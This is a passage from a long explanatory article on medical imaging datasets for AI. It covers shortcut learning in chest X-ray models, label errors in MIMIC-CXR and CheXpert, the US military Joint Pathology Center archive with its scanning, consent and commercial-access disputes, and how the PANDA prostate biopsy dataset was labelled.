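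A model can therefore score well by detecting the chest drain. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease is called a shortcut. The model would then be most likely to fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that excluding images with drains lowered performance on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14.

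### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

A model can also use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 112,120 X-rays from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept each patient's images in a single set and used the Indiana images only for external validation.

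The network trained at the NIH scored an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at the NIH. The network trained on data from both hospitals seemed much better, with 0.931 on a test set that mixed their patients, but it scored only 0.815 in Indiana.

The mixed score was misleading. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined network on each hospital separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as for the networks trained at one hospital. Its advantage on the mixed test came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label and only 1.2% of the NIH images did. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

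To use this shortcut, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. But most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source, so covering the markers wouldn't have solved the problem. The features that reveal an image's origin are called its site signature, and pathology slides have one too.

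The researchers then varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping everything else as similar as they could. Each new dataset had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

- With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana.
- With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

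This is strong evidence that the networks exploited the difference between hospitals. The size of the drop is less certain, since Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The labels also differed, because the Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

### COVID-19: one source for the sick, another for the healthy

In 2020, many teams tried to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They had few images of infected patients, so they took these from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then separated the two groups perfectly.

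DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt this kind of model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal publication 2021). Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, which volunteers had collected from scientific articles and websites, with ChestX-ray14 images of uninfected patients. Their second took both groups from the Valencia region of Spain. The models did well on held-out images from their own dataset, but those trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance when tested on the second. Models trained on the Spanish dataset also did badly on the first, so taking both groups from one region wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

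The researchers considered other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks did no better on outside images. The drop also remained when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which suggests that it didn't come from patients who tested positive but had no visible signs of the disease.

They then edited the images. Swapping the left/right markers between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient changed the model's prediction more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image made the model more confident that the patient had COVID-19, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources. These tests are more persuasive than heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image a network relies on, since they change one feature and measure the effect.

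DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external validation can miss a shortcut. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a model that recognises a patient's sex will appear to work in both.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues reviewed this research more broadly in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2021). They found 2,212 studies, examined 61 in detail and judged none of the models ready for clinical use. One problem was "Frankenstein datasets", their term for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. A developer could train a model on one dataset and test it on another without realising that both contained some of the same images.

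Careful curation does help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which images were COVID-19 cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset made by computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have these differences. The tests covered only particular shortcuts, so those three datasets may contain others.

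### What the DICOM header can reveal

The DICOM header of a chest X-ray usually records the machine's maker and model, the date and time, the exposure settings and the view. The view is a clue to how ill the patient is. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front. Those too ill to stand are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, from front to back, which makes the heart look larger.

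Hospitals that remove patients' identities before sharing images often delete or shift the dates too. Converting a file to an ordinary format such as PNG discards the rest of its header, unless someone saves it separately. For ChestX-ray14, the NIH team used display settings from the header to adjust the brightness, then released ordinary image files. Conversion also reduced each image from about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, and from at least 3,000 shades of grey to 255.

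Some information survived, including a code for each patient. Using these codes, Oakden-Rayner found that the 43% of patients with more than one X-ray accounted for 84% of the images. Many were probably intensive care patients who had nearly identical X-rays every day. The dataset is therefore less varied than its size suggests, and developers need the codes to keep patients from appearing in both the training and test sets.

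Zech and colleagues couldn't tell which NIH patients were inpatients, and said that the lack of such information kept them from working out what caused the differences between sites. Most of the Mount Sinai images had a field showing whether the scan was portable, and most of the portable ones also named the department. A network trained to tell whether a scan came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department classified all 6,254 test images correctly.

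The department field let the researchers test for the problem, but they learned its cause only when they looked at the images. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different makers, and the PACS stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model could use the type of machine as a shortcut even within one hospital.

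Software can now do some of this checking. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free tool that summarises a dataset and suggests images for a person to review. AutoQC can't recover a date or machine name that the publisher has deleted, and Rafferty and Rajan report that most public datasets still don't document how the images were acquired or processed.

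### The same faults in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits find that the old datasets are still widely used and still have these faults. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) lists current models, most of which were trained at least partly on MIMIC-CXR. It also notes that public datasets typically have labels from only one source, so users have nothing to compare the labels against.

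Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. The sample had equal numbers of common and rare findings, so these figures aren't error rates for the full datasets. Rafferty and Rajan also treated the label "Lung Lesion" as "Lung Cancer", which probably lowered agreement, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. But in 64 of the 70 disputed CheXpert cases, the original report supported the radiologist who rejected the label, so the labelling software had misread the report.

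*When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists identified an enlarged heart in 1,080 MIMIC-CXR studies, but the dataset's labels recorded it in only 14 of them. In 55 of the missed cases, the radiology report said the heart wasn't enlarged. The researchers concluded that the reports for the other 1,011 didn't mention an enlarged heart.

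The two audits are compatible. Rafferty and Rajan mostly checked images with a positive label, so they found diseases that the software had wrongly added. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues started with patients who had an enlarged heart, so they found cases that the reports had left out. But their figure of 14 in 1,080 can't apply to all of MIMIC-CXR. Only 16 of the 2,160 studies in their sample had a positive label for an enlarged heart, while Rafferty and Rajan's selection had 5,737 among 35,892 images. The smaller sample excluded portable scans and patients who went to intensive care, and it seems to have contained very few people whose reports mentioned the heart.

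Networks can still recognise where an image came from. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of the four datasets and gave them the same size and file compression. A network identified the correct dataset 99% of the time, even when given only the heart, lungs and nearby vessels. With just the outlines of the organs, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may reflect real differences between the patients. Recognising the source is harmful when the source also predicts the label, as it did in Zech and colleagues' data.

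Rafferty and Rajan tested seven network designs on all four datasets, and none was consistently reliable on outside images. One network trained on PadChest scored 0.944 on new PadChest images but 0.646 on CheXpert. Another trained on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.879 to 0.501 on CheXpert, which is no better than chance. These drops are much larger than those in the 2018 study. Because the same software labelled both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the drop to chance may reflect differences in how the image files were processed as well as differences between hospitals.

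Newer models that combine images with text have similar problems. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examines the chest-drain shortcut in one of them. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) states its main result in its title.

The patients in these datasets also differ from those elsewhere. In PadChest, only 6.3% of the images that Rafferty and Rajan used came from people under 40, and their network's AUROC for this group was 0.682, compared with 0.966 for people aged 40 to 64. They attribute such gaps mainly to small numbers. That can't be the whole explanation, because people over 65 supplied 62.6% of the images and the network's AUROC for them was still only 0.824. X-rays that were digital from the start are easier to trace to their source if the publisher keeps the header, but this doesn't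 ensure that the labels are correct or the sample is representative.

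## The US military tissue archive: selection, consent and control

The world's largest collection of human pathology specimens is in Silver Spring, Maryland. It belongs to the Joint Pathology Center (JPC), which gives US federal hospitals second opinions on difficult cases. Most of the collection is still on glass slides, whereas the chest X-ray datasets came from hospitals that already had their images on disk. Before an AI developer can use the collection, someone has to decide which slides to scan, who pays for the scanning, and whether the patients have a say.

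The Military Health System's *Digital Pathology Program* (2025) puts the holdings at about 55 million slides, 31 million paraffin blocks and more than 500,000 "wet" samples, which are pieces of tissue kept in a preservative such as formalin. AMSUS's *From the AFIP to Age of AI* (2026), a session outline from a conference for federal health professionals, puts the number of slides at more than 60 million.

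### A collection of second opinions, and of closed hospitals

The archive began in 1862 as the Army Medical Museum, which collected specimens from the Civil War. In the 20th century it became a consultation service. Pathologists who were unsure of a diagnosis sent in slides and often a tissue block, and the experts who replied kept the material. By the 1950s about 75,000 new cases were arriving each year. Civilian doctors could use the service until September 2010. The Joint Pathology Center (JPC) took over in 2011 and accepts cases only from federal pathologists.

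The Defense Department asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, how it should use the collection. The resulting report, *Future Uses of the Department of Defense Joint Pathology Center Biorepository* (2012), counts 7.4 million cases from about 3.2 million people. Some 3.2 million of the cases are mainly second opinions. Most of the other 4.2 million came from military hospitals that had closed, and they cover everything those hospitals did in routine care. A third of the closed-hospital cases have records but no tissue, which leaves roughly 2.8 million with specimens. By this count, second-opinion cases make up only a little over half of those with tissue, although people often describe the archive as a second-opinion collection.

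### What referral does to disease frequencies

Pathologists refer cases they find difficult, so a referral collection contains a far higher proportion of rare and puzzling disease than a hospital sees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the tumours in some organ are of a rare type, and that pathologists refer half of the rare ones but only 2% of the common ones. Of 10,000 tumours, 50 rare and 198 common ones would reach the archive. The rare type would make up about 20% of the collection, 20 times its true share.

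A model that classifies 90% of each type correctly would be right 69% of the time when it labels a tumour in the archive as the rare type. In an ordinary hospital, where only 1% of tumours are of the rare type, it would be right 8% of the time. Its AUROC could be the same in both places, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common each type is.

A developer who knows the referral rates can correct for this by giving the common cases more weight. But the archive has no record of the cases that pathologists didn't refer, so the rates are guesses. The common tumours in the archive are also the ones that looked odd enough to puzzle a pathologist, so the training data may include no typical examples, and weighting can't correct for that.

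The same bias is an advantage for learning to recognise rare diseases, since a single hospital may see a particular tumour only once in several years. The closed-hospital cases could supply the ordinary examples. The Institute of Medicine thought these cases no more valuable than any other hospital's, and advised the Joint Pathology Center to keep them only as long as laboratory rules required. The centre refused. Its working group argued in *The Institute of Medicine Committee Recommendations* (2016) that the material had a distinct military character and might serve as controls in future research. Keeping the cases looks like the right decision for AI training, although their records usually give only the patient's name, the hospital, a specimen number and the diagnosis.

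### Thirty-seven years of scanning

The JPC was scanning 1.5 million slides a year when Paxton (2025) interviewed its leaders for *Joint pathology center collection poised to play big role in medical AI*. At that rate, scanning 55 million slides would take about 37 years, and 60 million would take 40.

On behalf of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, Lander (2020) proposed in *Joint Pathology Center (JPC) Repository Enhancement* that the centre scan one to two million slides in the first year, double its output in the second and finish within a decade. Finishing in ten years would require scanning 5.5 million slides a year, nearly four times the 2025 rate.

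Preparing and checking the slides takes longer than scanning them. Scanner speed held Utrecht back for years but is no longer the main obstacle. Lander puts scanning at about a minute per slide, so three machines running nonstop could handle 1.5 million a year. Staff must find each slide among thousands of boxes, clean it by hand, match it to its records and check the scanned image. Matching is slow because the old slides have no barcodes, and checking a hundred images can take hours. Lander's budget was $10 million to $15 million for the first one to two million slides, or $5 to $15 each. At that rate, the whole archive would cost $275 million to $825 million. Lander wanted the price below $2 a slide.

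With decades of work ahead, the order of scanning determines what any developer can train on. Lander suggested starting with newer slides, whatever they showed, because they need less cleaning. The centre had previously chosen slides by disease. Each policy produces a different dataset:

- Newest first gives clean images quickly, but with fewer years of follow-up. Because the centre stopped taking civilian cases in 2010, the newest slides also come only from patients of federal doctors.
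- Disease by disease gives many examples of a few conditions. The centre's priorities include testicular cancer, the most common cancer among serving troops, and infections that could disable a unit in the field.

Neither dataset would match the archive's mix of cases, let alone an ordinary hospital's. A random sample would at least let developers measure the difference. At the 2025 rate, scanning 100,000 slides would take less than a month, though staff would need longer to fetch them from scattered boxes.

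### Old slides and old names

A recent slide may need only a wipe with a cloth. Some older ones have dried out or crystallised, according to Lander, and a technician has to scan them by hand or cut a new section from the block. The new section has fresh stain, so the image of an old case can look modern. If most examples of a rare disease came from old slides and most of a common one from new slides, a model could learn to recognise the age of the slide, much as the pneumonia models learned to recognise the hospital.

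The Institute of Medicine cites a 2008 assessment in which about 75% of specimen retrievals from the second-opinion collection yielded the requested records. Most of the wet tissue the assessors examined had dried out, but antibody tests still worked on even the oldest specimens, so a specimen's usefulness depends on the purpose.

How long an archive keeps its material also affects the data. The JPC's request form, which the Institute of Medicine reproduces, commits the centre to keeping slides permanently but blocks for only ten years, unless the sender wants them back sooner. But keeping the material cost less than inspecting it, and by 2015 the centre had decided to keep every specimen indefinitely unless a pathologist judged it unusable.

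The Military Health System's *Joint Pathology Center Advances Collaborative Medical Research to Improve Patient Care* describes a pilot programme to save veterans' tissue that hospitals would otherwise discard after the usual ten years. By October 2025 the plan covered millions of blocks and slides, 10 to 20 years old, from veterans' hospitals across the country, according to a talk listed in the Digital Pathology Association's *PV25 Speakers*. These may be better training material than the century-old specimens because they are linked to electronic health records and the patients' later history is already known.

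An old diagnosis can be wrong by today's standards even if it was right when the pathologist made it. "Malignant fibrous histiocytoma" was once among the most common diagnoses for cancers of soft tissue, such as muscle and fat. The World Health Organization's classification no longer includes it, and pathologists now divide those tumours among several other types. Someone has to look at the slide again to update such a label, because software can't just swap one name for another. Some cases also need molecular tests that didn't exist at the time.

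Paxton reports that John Fetsch, a retired pathologist who specialised in soft tissue tumours, has spent several years on this work. He has reviewed more than 20,000 cases, many of them decades old, and updated the diagnoses to current terminology. The cases include every soft tissue tumour in the WHO classification. Another of the centre's pathologists, Isabell Sesterhenn, circled the cancer on slides from more than 2,000 surgically removed prostates.

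This work makes the old slides usable as training data, but it is much slower than scanning, and the model learns one expert's judgement. The prostate algorithms also learned from whole prostates, and the centre's director, Mark Lyman, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how they perform on needle biopsies, which doctors use to make the initial diagnosis.

### Google's offer

Few institutions can afford to scan tens of millions of slides, so the centre was open to offers of help. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, used internal emails and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. In December 2015 Niels Olson, a Navy doctor who was already scanning slides with Google in San Diego, sent the centre an eight-page proposal from the company. Under the proposal, Google would train algorithms on the archive, with neither side paying the other, and the government would keep ownership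 of the slides and data. Olson asked the centre's leaders to keep the plan out of the press.

Two Google scientists toured the warehouse in February 2016, and one of them then listed the data the company wanted. The "must haves" were diagnoses, pathology and radiology images, gender, ethnicity, and dates of birth and death. The scientist classed patients' other illnesses, later hospital stays and cause of death as "high-value" information. In return for scanning the slides at its own expense, Google wanted exclusive access for at least four years. It also wanted to be able to charge the government for storing and using the images.

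The centre's staff had several objections. Francisco Rentas, who ran the tissue operations, pointed out that Google's competitors would want the archive too. Edward Stevens, a senior manager, asked whether the law required open bidding and disliked the request for secrecy. Clayton Simon, the director at the time, feared that so much detail could identify patients. He also had no authority to commit the government to future payments. The centre broke off the talks in 2017, after a Google lawyer pressed Rentas to sign.

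Google disputes that the terms were bad for the government. Its spokesperson, Ted Ladd, told ProPublica that the company wanted to help digitise the slides before they deteriorated. He said it sought exclusive access only in the early stages, so that it could scan the slides, with patients' identities removed, and check the quality of the data before handing it back. The two accounts may describe the same terms, because the early stages could easily have lasted four years. Even at that pace, Google would have had to scan almost 14 million slides a year to get through 55 million. Other developers would have had to wait, whatever the reason for the exclusivity.

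The dispute over patient details is harder to settle, because both sides had a point. Lander wrote that slide images without medical records "will have limited utility", and a model can't learn to predict survival without data on when patients died. But exact dates, combined with ethnicity and a rare disease, may identify one person. The standard US method of de-identifying health records reduces birth and death dates to the year. Survival can still be estimated roughly from those years, except for cancers that kill within months. A trusted intermediary could also calculate the days from diagnosis to death and share only that figure.

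### From Congress to the 2026 system

In 2021 the centre chose Johns Hopkins to help with a pilot scanning project, and two small companies to build search tools. Google complained to Pentagon leaders that it had been unfairly excluded, warned that the slides were "degrading rapidly each day", and hired lobbyists. The House Armed Services Committee then criticised the speed of the scanning in a report accompanying the 2023 defence bill, and ordered an assessment of the project. Google confirmed it had suggested the language calling for the assessment. The centre's leaders answered that the work was going to plan and that they had scanned a million slides.

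In July 2023 Senator Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on military personnel, opened an inquiry into the affair. ProPublica reported that she wrote to Google and the Defense Department, accusing the company of trying to broker a private deal and defence officials of favouritism. Her office said the letters could lead to a Senate investigation and new laws. The department declined to comment. Google referred reporters to its earlier statement that its work with the centre "unfortunately never got off the ground".

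By 2026 the centre was running the project on its own computers. The Defense Health Agency's *The Joint Pathology Center Digital Pathology* (2026), a privacy assessment from February, describes two unconnected systems, one for images without patients' identities and one for identifiable images. A third program uses AI to find tissue samples that look alike. Google is not among the companies the assessment lists as suppliers of the centre's contract staff. The outline of the AMSUS session in March refers to "current blockers, challenges & limitations" in the digitisation.

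The same assessment states that patients can neither object to the collection of their personal information nor consent to particular uses of it, because the system isn't where the information was first collected. Most of these patients probably had no chance to refuse earlier either. The Institute of Medicine found that the centre had no consent forms on file, and thought it "highly unlikely" that the hospitals had told patients their tissue might go to a distant archive or be used for research.

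### Sloan Kettering, Paige and Tempus

Memorial Sloan Kettering made the kind of deal that the military centre turned down. In February 2018 the start-up Paige announced that it had $25 million in funding and exclusive rights to the hospital's archive of 25 million slides. The licence ran for eight years, according to the New York State Science and Technology Law Center's *Should Board Members be Prohibited from Investing in or Holding Board Positions*. In return the hospital received about 9% of the company. Paige's three founders were the head of the hospital's pathology department, the head of one of its research laboratories and a member of its board. Three other board members invested in the company.

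That September, ProPublica and *The New York Times* reported anger among the hospital's pathologists, some of whom had learned of the deal online. They objected that the founders had received shares in a company built on 60 years of other people's diagnoses, and that patients didn't know their data was being used commercially. Lawyers who specialise in charities asked how the hospital knew it was getting a fair price, since it had neither invited other bids nor commissioned an independent valuation.

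The hospital replied that the technology was valuable and very expensive to develop, and that board members had invested only after it failed to find outside investors. An ethics board had approved the project. Paige received no tissue, only images and diagnoses without patients' identities, and it did not have exclusive use of slides from federally funded research. The hospital also promised to put any income from its shares back into research. It barred board members from investing in its future start-ups, but the ban didn't apply to Paige.

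Between 30% and 40% of patients typically didn't consent to sharing their data. In its defence, the hospital said it would remove all personal health information from these patients' images and notes. Declining to consent therefore didn't keep a patient's slides out of the project. This was legal, but patients who had declined might reasonably have expected their slides to be left out.

In 2025 Tempus, a US company that sells genetic tests and medical data, bought Paige for $81.25 million, mostly in shares. That was less than 40% of the money Paige was known to have raised, according to MedTech Dive. Tempus gained access to almost 7 million scanned slides, with clinical and molecular data, and planned to use them to train a large cancer model. MedTech Dive reports that the slides came from 45 countries, while Fierce Biotech's *Tempus claims AI pathology developer Paige in $81M deal* reports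 that they were licensed from Sloan Kettering. Both may be right, because Sloan Kettering receives slides from elsewhere for second opinions, in which case it licensed images from some patients who had never been there.

The price also gives some reason to doubt claims that slide archives are highly lucrative. It comes to about $12 per scanned slide for the entire company, including its approved software, which is within the range Lander budgeted for scanning alone.

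An eight-year licence from 2017 or 2018 would expire in 2025 or 2026 unless the parties extended it. Expiry wouldn't undo training already done. Paige's products remain on the market under their new owner. In September 2026, the scanner maker Leica Biosystems added two of them to its online store for pathology software (Imaging Technology News, *Leica Biosystems Adds Pathology Products to Aperio AI Store*, 2026).

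### When researchers need consent

The United States and the United Kingdom both allow much research on stored tissue without new consent, but their rules for tissue from dead people are very different.

| Material | United States | England, Wales and Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover tissue from a living patient, identity removed | No consent needed | No consent needed if a research ethics committee approves the project |
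| Tissue taken after death | The federal research rule doesn't apply | Consent from the person before death, a nominated representative or a close relative, unless the tissue was already in storage on 1 September 2006 |
| Scans and records, identity removed | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Identifiable records of living people | Consent, or a waiver from an ethics board | Consent, or official approval to use confidential records without it |
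| Identifiable records of dead people | Privacy rule applies for 50 years, but researchers don't need the family's permission | The duty of confidentiality continues after death |

The Common Rule, the main US rule on human research, protects living people whom the researcher can identify. A hospital may therefore remove the name from a leftover biopsy and give the tissue to a researcher without the government regarding the work as research on a human subject, according to the New York State Science and Technology Law Center. In 2015 federal agencies proposed requiring consent even for tissue without a name attached, but they dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2017.

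Neither the Common Rule nor the health privacy rule now applies to a soldier who died in 1918. Serving troops have extra consent protections in research. The JPC's own policy goes further than the Common Rule by requiring an ethics board to approve every research use of the archive, including the use of data alone.

In the UK, the Human Tissue Act 2004 followed a scandal over hospitals, including Alder Hey in Liverpool, that had kept dead children's organs without their parents' knowledge. The scandal helps explain why the Act is strict about tissue taken after death. Scotland has a separate law.

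The US rule classes a person as living or dead at the time of the research, while the UK Act does so at the time the doctor took the tissue. Under the UK Act, a biopsy therefore still counts as tissue from a living person after the patient dies. Most pathology archives consist largely of biopsies and surgical specimens, so the stricter UK rule on the dead matters less for them than it first appears.

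The Act covers material that contains human cells, so it applies to a glass slide but not to a scan of it. Once a laboratory has lawfully made the scan, data protection law and the duty of confidentiality govern its use. Data protection law applies only to living people who can be identified. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential records used for research, but the opt-out doesn't cover anonymised data.

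### Should archives be reused without asking?

There is a strong practical case for reusing the slides without consent. Nobody could trace all of the JPC's 3.2 million patients, many of whom are dead. Seeking consent only from those who can be found would add another selection bias to a collection that already has several. If the 30% to 40% at Sloan Kettering who didn't consent differ from other patients in age, ethnicity or illness, a dataset without them would represent patients like them less well.

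Research on the archive has also saved lives. In 1983, researchers examined its cases of Reye's syndrome, a disease that damages children's brains and livers, and found a link with aspirin. The US drug regulator then issued a warning, and cases fell. In the 1990s, a team examined more than 100 autopsy cases from the 1918 influenza pandemic before finding one that contained the virus's genetic material. Those patients couldn't have agreed to genetic sequencing because it hadn't been invented.

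However, many of the patients were soldiers, who had little choice about where they were treated. Staff at the JPC discussed the case of Henrietta Lacks, whose cancer cells Johns Hopkins took in 1951 without her knowledge and which companies later turned into products. Removing names also protects people less as datasets become more detailed. Someone happy to help a university study a disease may object to a company having sole use of the same slide.

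These objections are much stronger against secrecy and exclusive deals than against research itself. As a compromise, the Institute of Medicine advised the centre in 2012 to announce publicly that it used the archive for research, list the active projects, and let people ask whether it held their tissue and exclude it from research. The centre's response describes ethics review and the removal of identities but no way to opt out, and the 2026 assessment indicates that there still isn't one. An opt-out would do nothing for the dead, and perhaps few people would use it. But it would give living veterans a choice with little loss to the dataset, and it is hard to see a good reason not to offer one.

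### The same questions in radiology

Most of these questions apply to radiology archives too. A Boston hospital released the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR after an ethics board waived individual consent. Removing a name doesn't always hide the patient's identity, because software can reconstruct a recognisable face from a head scan. Companies also seek every kind of hospital data. In 2017 British regulators reprimanded a hospital for giving the records of more than 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's sister company, without making sure the patients understood.

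Tissue raises some problems that scans of the body don't. A tissue block contains the patient's DNA, and researchers can use up the block. The JPC doesn't let blocks leave the building for research, and by 2015 it had not used up any. Researchers can copy an X-ray as many times as they like, and the Human Tissue Act doesn't apply to it.

The late arrival of scanning also weakened the bargaining position of pathology archives. A hospital with a working PACS can share its X-rays with ten developers for little more than the cost of removing patients' identities and copying the files. The JPC had tens of millions of slides and only a handful of working scanners, so a company could offer to pay for digitisation in exchange for exclusive access. Radiology departments could face the same choice over their old film, but not over images that were digital from the start.

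## PANDA and CAMELYON: how archived slides get their labels

Few institutions can have an expert re-diagnose 20,000 old cases, as the US military archive did. Developers more often copy the diagnosis from the original report, pay pathologists to grade a smaller number of slides, or combine the two. PANDA (Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment) is a public set of 10,616 prostate biopsies from two centres that labelled them differently. CAMELYON is a public set of 1,399 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, and its makers could settle doubtful cases with a second stain.

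### How pathologists grade prostate cancer

In a prostate biopsy, a doctor usually takes 10 to 12 thin cores of tissue with a needle. If a core contains cancer, the pathologist judges how far the cancer's glands have lost their normal structure. In pattern 3 the glands are still separate, in pattern 4 they have fused or are poorly formed, and in pattern 5 they have mostly disappeared. The Gleason score combines the most common pattern with the highest of the others. Grand Challenge's *Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment (PANDA) Challenge* gives the example of a biopsy with mostly pattern 3 and some pattern 4, which scores 3+4. The pathologist then converts the score into one of five grade groups.

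| Gleason score | Grade group |
|---|---|
| 3+3 | 1 |
| 3+4 | 2 |
| 4+3 | 3 |
| 4+4, 3+5 or 5+3 | 4 |
| 4+5, 5+4 or 5+5 | 5 |

Groups 2 and 3 differ only in whether pattern 4 makes up less or more than half of the cancer. Pathologists judge this by eye and often disagree. In *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning* (2019), Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues asked 15 pathologists and trainees from ten countries to grade 100 biopsies, and compared their grades with an expert consensus. They measured agreement with quadratic Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one. The median reader scored 0.819, the worst 0.473 and the best 0.947.

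Specialists disagree too. *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence* (Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2019) reports that 23 experienced prostate pathologists graded the same 87 biopsies, and that each one's average agreement with the others was between 0.60 and 0.73 on linear kappa. This measure penalises near misses more than quadratic kappa does, so the figures don't mean that specialists agree less than ordinary pathologists.

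### Two centres, two kinds of label

Radboud University Medical Center, in the Netherlands, took its training labels from routine reports. The team searched its records from 2012 to 2017 and chose patients to cover the full range of Gleason scores. For each patient with cancer, it scanned the one slide that showed the most aggressive or most extensive part of the tumour. A slide held up to six biopsies. Medical students outlined each one, worked out which sentence of the report described it, and copied the grade. The team excluded 167 of 1,410 scans because they were blurred or because the report was inconclusive or didn't match the tissue.

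Karolinska Institutet, in Sweden, used biopsies from a study that had invited men aged 50 to 69 for prostate cancer testing. One pathologist, Lars Egevad, graded every core without knowing the men's clinical details, and marked the cancer with a pen. Each grade belonged to a core from the start, so nobody had to match it to a report later. Ström and colleagues relied on one person so that the training data wouldn't contain similar tissue with conflicting grades. Egevad was a good choice because his average agreement among the 23 specialists was 0.73, but a model trained on one person's grades also learns that person's grading habits.

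To measure the errors in Radboud's method, the organisers had students label the test biopsies in the same way, then compared the results with grades from three experts. Their design document, *The PANDA challenge*, reports that the students' labels gave the right grade group for 72.0% of biopsies, with a kappa of 0.853. More than a quarter were wrong, although the high kappa implies that most of these were close. The errors came from both the original diagnoses and the matching. The document says that Karolinska's labels also contain errors, but gives no figure.

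A model can still perform well after training on labels with errors on this scale. Radboud's system learned from such labels and agreed with the experts more closely than the labels did, with a kappa of 0.918. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of biopsies, but the model learns any consistent bias, such as a hospital's tendency to grade high.

Many developers remove suspect labels. The instructions for one evaluation toolkit, *PANDA (Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment)*, list 9,555 images after this cleaning, 10% fewer than before. One competing team's code notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, describe removing 20% of the Radboud labels for one of its models. The usual method is to drop or change labels that differ greatly from a model's predictions. This catches many mistakes, but it can also discard correct labels on unusual cancers, the cases most important for training.

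### How the label became tied to the centre

The two halves of PANDA contain very different mixtures of disease, according to the counts in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022).

| Training biopsies | Radboud | Karolinska |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 19% | 35% |
| Grade group 1 | 17% | 33% |
| Grade group 2 | 13% | 12% |
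| Grade group 3 | 18% | 6% |
| Grade group 4 | 15% | 9% |
| Grade group 5 | 19% | 5% |
| Total | 5,160 | 5,456 |

Radboud used a 3DHistech scanner and Karolinska used Hamamatsu and Aperio scanners, so the images differ by site in ways a model can recognise. Recognising the site helps a model predict the grade, because high grades were more common among Radboud's biopsies. Ranking every Radboud biopsy above every Karolinska one, without looking at the tissue, gives an AUROC of 0.64 for grade groups 4 and 5. The hospital shortcut in the chest X-ray study of pneumonia was a stronger version of the same problem.

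Evening out the grades would not solve the whole problem, because the centres also labelled differently. Suppose Egevad tends to call a borderline cancer group 2, while the same cancer tends to be group 3 in Radboud's reports. A model can then reduce its training errors by recognising the scanner and adjusting the grade, but that adjustment is meaningless at a third hospital. To detect the problem, someone would have to label a sample of slides by both methods.

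Karolinska's pen marks are a more obvious shortcut. The ink sits beside the cancer, so a model can learn to detect ink, just as the chest X-ray models could detect drains. Developers have to remove the marks or crop them out.

### A stronger standard for testing

The organisers put much more work into the test labels. Three specialists independently graded all 550 Radboud biopsies. They fully agreed on 333 (61%), and a majority vote settled another 139 where the differences were small. Fifteen were excluded because they could not be graded reliably. The other 63 went back to the specialist who had disagreed, along with the others' anonymised scores. The three then met to settle the last 27. Four specialists set the labels for Karolinska's test biopsies.

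The competition ran from April to July 2020 and drew 1,290 developers. Within ten days, one team had passed a kappa of 0.90 on the hidden test biopsies. The organisers then chose 15 teams and ran their algorithms on slides from other laboratories, without the teams' involvement.

| Test set | Who set the grades | Average kappa | Cancers detected | Benign biopsies correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
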